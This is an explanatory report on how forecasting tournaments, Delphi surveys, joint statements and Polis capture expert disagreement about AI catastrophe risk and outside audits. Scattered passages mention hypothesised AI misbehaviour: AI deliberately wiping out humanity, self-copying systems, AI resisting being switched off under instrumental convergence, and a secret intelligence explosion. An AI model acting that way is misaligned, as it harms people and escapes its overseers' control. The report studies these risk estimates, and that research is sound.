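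Each group would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. Learning that alignment researchers had halved their estimates would give the median worried participant 2.4 per cent of the maximum information and the median sceptic none. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried. A statement by safety researchers may therefore be a poor way for a legislator to persuade a sceptical colleague.

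These conditional forecasts are fragile. In one question, FRI asked about two incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Answering in ten minutes, the median worried participant said that this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37 per cent. When FRI asked again and gave participants about an hour, the median was 17 per cent, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. FRI also asked about only one event at a time, so several surprises together might close more of the gap than the table suggests.

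### What both groups expect in the long run

The groups agreed on much more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought AI had about a 90 per cent chance of outperforming people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by the end of the century. At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

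| When AI causes one of these disasters | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 per cent because each is a separate median. This group expects change to be slower, since some tasks may need people for a long time, robots may lag behind software, and societies may decide not to use the most powerful systems. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Truong and colleagues found a similar dispute about speed in the podcast interviews.

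The two groups' thousand-year forecasts agree partly because the question combines extinction with much milder outcomes. The sceptics gave a 4 per cent chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the worried group's figure. They gave only a 0.02 per cent chance that an AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by then, compared with the worried group's 12 per cent. People who agree on the total risk may therefore want auditors to test for different things.

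Many sceptics also considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. A legislator may be able to discuss audits with sceptics like these without first settling the probability. She would still have to ask what each of them would support, because being worried by a small risk does not commit anyone to a particular law.

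### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find questions that might explain more than the 2030 questions did. Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the world's population to below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10 per cent likely and that would substantially change this estimate.

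Some of those probabilities applied only if an earlier event had happened. To take an invented example, an expert might say that AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a serious cyberattack by 2030, and that if it does, governments have a 20 per cent chance of failing to respond. Events linked this way form a tree, which is a simple Bayesian network.

FRI turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters judged how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their own estimates of the risk. FRI then compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular questions. Among questions with a deadline of 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

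The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths to which the authorities respond ineffectively. Its value was 6.3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best of the popular questions. The next most informative was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for more than a year, or by keeping at least 5 per cent of adult citizens from voting in a national election. A legislature could write events this specific into law, so that stricter audits begin automatically if one occurs.

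The study is less informative about the gap between the camps. All the experts were very worried and all the superforecasters fairly sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues cannot tell whether differences between the groups came from their views of the risk, their training or their skill at forecasting. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI. Participants predicted how they would change their minds, but nobody yet knows whether they will. The method was also laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each.

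### Why the gap persisted

FRI chose the participants in the 2023 collaboration because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the worried ones. This explains much of the gap between the groups. The worried group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics', while in the tournament the specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Selection may also have made the gap harder to close, since people known for presenting a position well have usually heard the objections. But selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the tournament's participants did not converge either. FRI did not pick them for their views on AI, although people who worry about AI are probably more likely to specialise in its risks.

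Misunderstanding is a less likely cause of the disagreement. At the end of the collaboration, FRI asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's case largely matched the other's own. But people can repeat an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

Perhaps experts outside such projects are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI, mostly academics. He asked how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Some 63 per cent had at most heard of the term. Another 21 per cent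 knew it fairly well or well. Field's abstract wrongly gives this second figure as the share who had heard of it at all.

People who knew the safety literature less well tended to worry less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

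Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. He calls the link strong in his conclusion, but the correlation he reports between knowing about instrumental convergence and considering catastrophic risks overstated is only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample included some safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, and they may account for part of the link. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied.

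He also had participants read a short text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions significantly. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in FRI's collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on it and barely changed their views. Some AI researchers may never have worried about extinction because they are unfamiliar with the arguments, but that does not explain why people who know the arguments still reject them.

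A disagreement over the burden of proof fits the collaboration's results better. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require many things to go wrong. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and thought survival would require many things to go right, much as Soares argued against Carlsmith. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

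Rosenberg and colleagues base this explanation on the participants' comments and did not test it separately. They also do not know why people choose one starting point over the other, though they mention training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. Legislators still have to decide where the burden of proof lies. A bill can require a developer to show auditors that a model is safe before release, or let the developer release it unless the auditors find a specific danger. A worried witness and a sceptic who both support audits may still disagree about which of these rules the law should include.

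### What has happened since

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. These answers have not shown which group is right about extinction, but both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for specialists.

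Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. People with better short-term forecasts did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so the results do not show that the specialists are right about extinction. The superforecasters' poor results on AI progress are a reason to distrust their timelines, but they are little evidence about whether advanced AI would try to harm anyone or could do so.

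More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks. If they do, legislators would have better evidence about whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

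The cruxes from the adversarial collaboration have deadlines in 2030 or later. A positive answer can come early, but a negative answer cannot be final before the deadline. A negative answer on self-copying AI would reassure the worried group, but it would mean little if few outsiders had been able to test the most capable models by then. A law on audits could give more outsiders that access.

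## Repeated anonymous surveys: Delphi studies of AI risks and policies

Few experts can spare weeks for a debate like the one the Forecasting Research Institute organised in 2023. A Delphi study takes less of each person's time and can include hundreds of experts. The organisers send every expert the same questionnaire, then share the group's answers and reasons without names. Each expert may then change her answers, and the process repeats. Because the experts don't know who wrote what, a famous professor's opinion carries no extra weight and changing one's mind is not embarrassing.

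*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also claims that the rounds reduce "artificial disagreement", because experts who misunderstood a definition can correct their answers. Suppose one expert rates outside audits as useless because developers would choose and pay the auditors, while another rates them highly because she is thinking of a government inspectorate. If they read each other's comments, they may notice that they rated different kinds of audit. But this works only if experts write down what they had in mind. Otherwise, they can move towards the same number while still rating different things.

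### Three rounds with 272 experts

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran the study between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis.

They found experts through their own database, recommendations from other experts, professional contacts and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or on a recommendation, 163 took part. The whole panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

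The questionnaire covered 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The scale described ten areas of harm, three of which are shown here.

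| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
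| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

An expert who gave 20 points to the top level was estimating a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each expert assigned points for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

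### The panel's estimates

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Specialists | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
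| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, but no risk's chance of catastrophe fell below 5 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent).

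The severity scores are a poor guide to which risk is worst, because the top five are almost equal and very different beliefs can produce the same score. An expert who expects fewer than a hundred casualties and puts all her points on "substantial" gives a score of 3. So does an expert who sees an even chance of catastrophe and splits her points equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic". The chance of catastrophe is more useful to a legislator, but the count of 18 is not exact because the interval for false information extends below 10 per cent.

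The chances for different risks can't be combined either. If 18 risks each independently had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent, but it would be 10 per cent if all 18 were aspects of the same disaster. The researchers did not ask the panel for a combined figure, and they warn readers not to infer one.

At least some of the risks overlap, although the researchers write in their supplement that they chose this list partly because its categories were meant to be mutually exclusive. "Weapons and cyberattacks" refers to people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what the AI can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. The researchers admit that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. "Competitive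 dynamics" also overlaps with both, since a race between developers is mainly a reason why one of them might release a dangerous system.

### What changed between rounds

The published results do not quantify how much answers changed between rounds, so readers have little evidence that the rounds reduced artificial disagreement. The researchers have put their data online, where others can look for changes.

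The experts' comments show that some responded to each other. One raised the rating for firms that build AI into their products, because other experts had pointed out that these firms decide how AI-generated content reaches the public. Another read the majority's view but still disagreed, writing, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

The experts still differed widely at the end. The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of individual opinions, but they allow a rough estimate of the spread. If all 120 specialists on dangerous capabilities answered, the standard deviation of their estimates was about

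(26.4 − 16.9) / (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points.

Nobody can answer below zero, so a spread larger than the average means that a minority gave very high figures while many others were well below 21.5 per cent. The researchers confirm that respondents differed most over catastrophic outcomes. They suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements that a Delphi study cannot resolve, although the forecasters who tried it barely changed their estimates.

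### Different catastrophes behind the same number

Two experts who give the same probability of catastrophe may have different events in mind, but an average treats their answers as estimates of the same thing. One who puts the chance at 20 per cent may be thinking of an engineered pandemic that kills more than a million people, while another may mean fraud that costs $100 billion. The first may want auditors to check whether a model helps people make pathogens, and the second may care more about how banks identify their customers.

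The comments suggest that this happened. One expert wrote that AI financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", and the same figure appears in comments on cyberattacks and false information. It probably comes from dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. On this reading, the continuation of present losses would count as a catastrophe, even without a sudden disaster.

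Other experts were unsure what to count. One noted that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would be catastrophic on this scale, even if society was flourishing. Another asked whether to measure harm against a world without AI. For example, a patient might die because a biased medical formula kept her off a transplant list, but without the formula she might have needed a test that her insurance didn't cover.

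The scale added to the confusion. It has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophe after a pilot test but left the level below unchanged. It also equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, which is far less than governments in rich countries usually assume when they value safety measures. The researchers accept that the levels may not match across areas of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

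At least one disagreement over the meaning of a word remained after the survey rounds. The panel rated governments and regulators among those most responsible for addressing AI risks. One expert still called them "minimally responsible", arguing that holding them responsible would be like holding judges responsible for crimes. The same expert thought governments should make others deal with the risks, which is much of what the majority wanted. If both sides had avoided the word "responsible", they might have found little to disagree about. The questionnaire made such misunderstandings more likely because its single rating combined duty, ability and contribution to the harm.

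An adviser who runs a small Delphi study with her own witnesses could avoid some of this. She could ask about deaths and money separately, and have each witness describe the event they are estimating. In the next round, she would compare only estimates of the same event.

### Who was on the panel

The panel does not represent experts worldwide. Of the 211 members with a reported region, 79 per cent came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Only nine members worked for leading AI companies. The ratings might differ if the panel included more people from countries that use AI systems but do not build them.

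People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a long survey about its risks, and specialists may worry most about their own subject. When all 272 experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, excessive reliance on AI came eighth. It came 20th in the severity ratings, where each risk was rated only by people who claimed expertise in it. Specialists in this risk seem to have been less alarmed than the other experts, although the two questions also measure different things.

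### What the panel can say about audits

The study provides little evidence on whether audits work, because the researchers did not ask about specific measures. They deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have included strict outside audits and another only voluntary guidelines. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5 to 12 per cent in this scenario, but an adviser cannot attribute any particular share of that reduction to audits.

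The study is more helpful on who should bear the duty. For nearly every risk, the median expert considered developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible, while members of the public were among the most vulnerable. This supports a law aimed at large developers. Some experts disagreed, at least about particular risks. One argued that security faults lie in the finished system, not the model, and that whoever deploys the system should protect it. On that view, a law that requires audits only of developers would miss many faults.

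MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' public summary of the survey, attributes to the experts the conclusion that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. Some panel members wrote this in their comments, but the panel never voted on it. The researchers themselves reasonably argue that rules are needed because a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

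They also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite dam safety guidelines. But engineers can inspect a dam and compare it with dams that have failed. The researchers themselves say that the panel's percentages reflect what experts believe, not how often such events occur.

### Policies that experts want but do not expect

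A Policy Delphi, a variation from around 1970, is designed to identify the main options and the reasons people disagree about them rather than to produce a consensus, so it suits questions with no single correct answer. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study how Europe should govern AI. Of the 203 experts invited in the spring of 2024, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups, and very few came from industry.

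In the first round, participants rated statements about the future twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once for how desirable the outcome was and once for how probable. These are some of the average ratings:

| Statement | Desirable | Probable |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global institutions govern AI by the end of the decade | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 4.1 | 2.8 |
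| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Governments severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the policies experts most wanted were the ones they considered least probable. The first part of the table shows a clear gap between what experts wanted and what they expected, but "least probable" is too strong. Global institutions and citizen panels scored just below the middle of the scale for probability, and restrictions on larger models scored lower still, although experts wanted them less. With about 22 answers to each question, one or two people could change the order.

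A low probability is also a weak reason for a legislator to drop a policy, because its adoption depends partly on her, though it may be a sign of opposition to come. The separate ratings can also help an adviser question a witness who says that compulsory audits are "not a realistic option". She can ask whether he thinks audits would do harm or only doubts that parliament will pass them.

The second round dealt with specific policies, but none of the rated questions covered outside audits. The closest was whether the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, for example through standards and codes of practice. Eighty per cent disagreed. One participant said that companies in Britain had promised early access for testing and then failed to give it. Those who disagreed would not necessarily support audits, however, since they might prefer fines, liability or the break-up of large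 firms.

The experts had firmer views on enforcement. Eighty-four per cent considered it important to give the authorities enough resources to keep EU rules on AI effective as the technology changes. This was the highest-rated factor, ahead of a definition of AI broad enough to cover future technologies. A legislator could take this as advice to fund a regulator that can supervise the auditors, rather than rely on a carefully worded definition.

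The study was closer to two linked surveys than to a conventional Delphi. Ojanen and colleagues summarised the first round's findings only in general terms, did not ask participants to revise their answers, and added new people in the second round. Only 12 experts answered both rounds. The researchers wanted a wide range of views, which is a sensible aim for a Policy Delphi, but their results cannot show whether discussion changes anyone's mind.

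Some participants misunderstood a question that asked them to rate the importance of five aims from 1 to 5. They ranked the aims instead, using each number once. The researchers left the question out of their main results.

### Expert ratings of 27 measures

The best evidence on what experts think of audits comes from an ordinary single-round survey, reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). In August 2024, 76 experts rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures available to developers of the largest models would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons.

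Depending on the risk, between 62 and 87 per cent agreed that outside audits before release would do so. Nearly two-thirds also included audits among the ten measures they thought would work best together. The second result is more informative because an expert can agree with every measure on a list but can choose only ten.

The survey also separates three activities that a bill might call an "audit":

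- **Outsiders test the model.** The auditors get technical access and judge whether the model is safe. The 62 to 87 per cent refers to this.
- **Outsiders check the company's tests.** They examine how well the company looks for dangerous capabilities. Agreement was 63 to 83 per cent.
- **A risk assessment comes before release.** It considers likely misuse and dangerous capabilities, and the company might carry it out itself. Agreement was 70 to 86 per cent.

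Experts rated risk assessments about as highly as outside tests of the model, but several commented that the value of a risk assessment depends on who does it, because a company has an interest in releasing its product. They also had reservations about outside audits, because there are no standard tests, auditors need both independence and expertise, and even a good audit may miss biases or harms that develop slowly.

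The most important limitation is that Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that each measure was compulsory, well executed and supervised by a competent regulator. Suppose an expert thinks that good audits would reduce risk by 2 percentage points, but sees only a 30 per cent chance that her country will carry them out well, and expects bad audits to achieve nothing. She can strongly agree in the survey that audits are effective, yet expect a law requiring them to reduce risk by only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 percentage points.

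The survey did not ask about costs either, and Uuk and colleagues warn that agreeing that a measure works does not mean endorsing it. They still conclude that regulators should make independent audits compulsory, which requires a judgement about costs that their participants did not give. The percentages also do not show how much audits would reduce risk, since an expert who expects a small reduction and one who expects a large one can tick the same box.

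The figure for feasibility is also easy to misread. Participants could mark a measure as "not feasible" if the science was not mature enough, and 98 per cent did not do so for outside audits. Uuk and colleagues report this as 98 per cent of experts considering such audits technically feasible, but some may not have thought about feasibility at all. Only 24 of the 76 commented on the feasibility of any measure.

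The researchers approached 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey. People from industry made up 17 per cent of those approached but only 8 per cent of those who finished, or about six people. A larger industry group might have said more about delays and the protection of trade secrets. An adviser could show the three descriptions of an audit to her witnesses, including some from industry, and ask which they support. She could then ask what it would cost, how much risk it would remove, and how likely the country is to have a regulator able to supervise it.

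## Statements that opposed groups both accept

Opposed groups can also write down the statements they would all endorse. This doesn't require anyone to change their mind, which is an advantage given how little the worried and sceptical forecasters changed their views after weeks of argument. A shared statement is more useful to a legislator than an average of the groups' views, provided that both sides mean the same thing by it.

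### A joint article by opponents

In April 2025, two groups published very different forecasts. *AI 2027* describes a near future in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual effects like those of electricity or the internet. The groups have since argued in public. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disputes six of its opponents' theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

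In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop and tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they failed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a text from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result was *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025). In shortened form, its eleven points are:

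1. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans.
2. Strong AGI built and used within the next decade would not be normal.
3. AI will soon match human experts on most existing tests.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then.
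5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. Today's AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
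11. A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Both groups want independent auditors to evaluate the safety of AI systems regularly during training and again at the end. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers. But they use the word "required" only when they say that developers should be transparent about their safety measures. They don't mention who would choose or pay the auditors, or what would happen to a system that fails an audit. A legislator who wants to cite the article in support of a bill for compulsory audits should first ask its authors whether they would support the bill.

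### Old agreements and conditional ones

The groups probably shared most of the near-term forecasts before they met, since they could not find a strong disagreement at the workshop. Their support for transparency and government expertise also seems to predate the article, because they consider these measures sensible whether or not AI progress speeds up. Nobody recorded their views on each point beforehand, so these inferences are partly guesswork.

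Both groups now accept that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but this agreement is newer than the others. When *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2028 for strong AGI, so he could hardly have signed such a statement. By November 2025, his median was 2030. He and his co-authors attribute the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, not to the discussions with their opponents.

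Other points are acceptable to both sides only because they contain an "if", an "at least" or a general term. The two sides would continue these sentences very differently:

| Both accept | *AI 2027* authors | *Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | It will more likely than not arrive by then | It needs slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will match experts on most tests | Some tests show how close AI is to automating AI research | People will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
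| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | It will soon matter more than any earlier technology | It will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did |
| Alignment should not be the only defence | Other defences will fail against superhuman AI | Other defences will help manage the effects of AI |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Automated research could well cause one | Outside bottlenecks will probably prevent one |

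Two groups can accept the same conditional statement and still disagree greatly about how likely the condition is. One group might put the chance of strong AGI within the decade at 60 per cent and the other at 3 per cent, yet both could agree that if it arrived, the world would stop being normal. That statement is also nearly true by definition, because strong AGI means a system that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

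Conditional statements can still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI arrives within the decade. The adviser therefore knows what would count against their view, which many witnesses never say about their own. The two groups are also working on measures that would show earlier which future is coming.

A guide to Kapoor and Narayanan's view on the website AI as Normal Technology explains why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. A compromise date for strong AGI would be a forecast that neither side believes. The joint article avoids this problem because it does not propose compromises where the two sides disagree. However, it covers only two of the four camps, and a critic of concentrated power or an accelerationist might reject several of its points.

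### Twenty-two scientists on automated AI research

In September 2026, 22 authors published a longer joint text on the most disputed of these subjects, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include the university scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (*Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026), so their signatures do not commit their employers.

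Some of these authors work for companies that the proposed rules would restrict, so their interests differ. But they all signed a text that calls for urgent preparation, and Kapoor, Narayanan and LeCun did not sign it. The joint article is therefore stronger evidence that a policy appeals to people with opposed forecasts.

Some researchers argue that AI systems could do a growing share of AI research and help build better successors, which would then do more of it. Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, a number called r that measures how much extra progress comes from more research labour relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, progress fades.

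Earlier research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. From the averages behind these figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that r stays the same, and that no shortage of computing power or data gets in the way. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for r also includes values below 1. The past data come from years in which computing power grew quickly too, which may have made r look higher than it is.

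Chan and colleagues describe these uncertainties and claim only that automated research "could" cause an explosion. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept that claim and still think the outcome unlikely, because they expect bottlenecks that the calculation leaves out.

Some of the proposed rules would help settle this dispute by having companies report how much research they have automated and how they divide spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. Regulators could then estimate r better and see whether bottlenecks were slowing progress. Both texts favour letting outsiders see what happens inside the companies, but Chan and colleagues want reports to go to governments and auditors, while the joint article calls for information to reach the public.

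On audits, Chan and colleagues go further than the joint article. They suggest that governments could require independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside certain companies. The United States already has similar arrangements for nuclear power stations and banks. Stricter rules would apply mainly to companies whose AI is among the best at AI research.

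The 22 authors did not firmly endorse most of these measures. They want policymakers to gain visibility urgently, but introduce nearly every specific rule as something to "consider". Summaries can easily lose this caution. The paper mentions possible limits on how far capabilities can increase within a given period, which a summary by GovAI, a research organisation, describes as "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth". InfoCom reports that the researchers propose auditors inside the companies. An adviser who read only the summaries might tell her committee that 22 leading scientists want a speed limit.

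A small interview study suggests that transparency measures have wider support than hard limits. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers. Almost all of them favoured transparency measures, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines".

### How Polis scores a statement

The joint article needed a mediator and several rounds of rewriting for a handful of authors. Polis, a free web application, looks for shared statements among hundreds of people. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it works:

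1. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's statements. They can agree, disagree or pass.
2. The software records the votes in a table as +1, −1 or 0. If a participant has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.
3. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together. The technique, principal components analysis, finds the directions in which the votes differ most.
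4. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them best.
5. It scores each statement by how widely the groups agree with it.

The groups are based on how people vote, so nobody has to decide in advance who belongs to which group. This partly answers Bristow and colleagues' objection to sorting people by stereotype.

For the score, the software first estimates each group's rate of agreement as

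(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2),

and then multiplies the rates of all the groups. The added 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from having too much influence. If only one member of a group has voted and she agrees, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100 per cent.

Suppose there is a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
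|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 agree | 2 agree | 78% | 77/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Statement B | 52 agree | 13 agree | 65% | 53/82 × 14/22 ≈ 0.41 |

A simple majority vote would favour A, but B scores three times as high because most people in both groups accept it.

A weakness of multiplication is that strong support in one group can make up for weak support in another. Leaving out the small correction, a statement with 95 and 50 per cent agreement scores 0.475, slightly more than one with 68 per cent in both groups, which scores 0.462. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a stricter rule that ranks each statement by its support in the least favourable group. Under that rule, the second statement wins by 68 to 50. A legislator who needs every camp to tolerate a law might prefer this rule.

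Polis scores fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 70 per cent agreement in every group scores 0.49 with two groups but 0.17 with five. An adviser can therefore compare scores within one consultation but not between consultations with different numbers of groups.

### Taiwan: from taxis to AI

Taiwan first used Polis on a national question in 2015, when Uber's legal status was in dispute. Volunteers from a project called vTaiwan organised the exercise and invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements, and the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, which left 1,238 participants and 98 statements.

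The participants in vTaiwan's discussion of Uber fell into two groups, one for the company and one against it. They disagreed about whether Uber was regulated enough and whether its drivers were safer. But both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance, and nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport generally. vTaiwan's online votes lead to face-to-face meetings and eventually to law, so participants could discuss what their shared statements would mean in practice.

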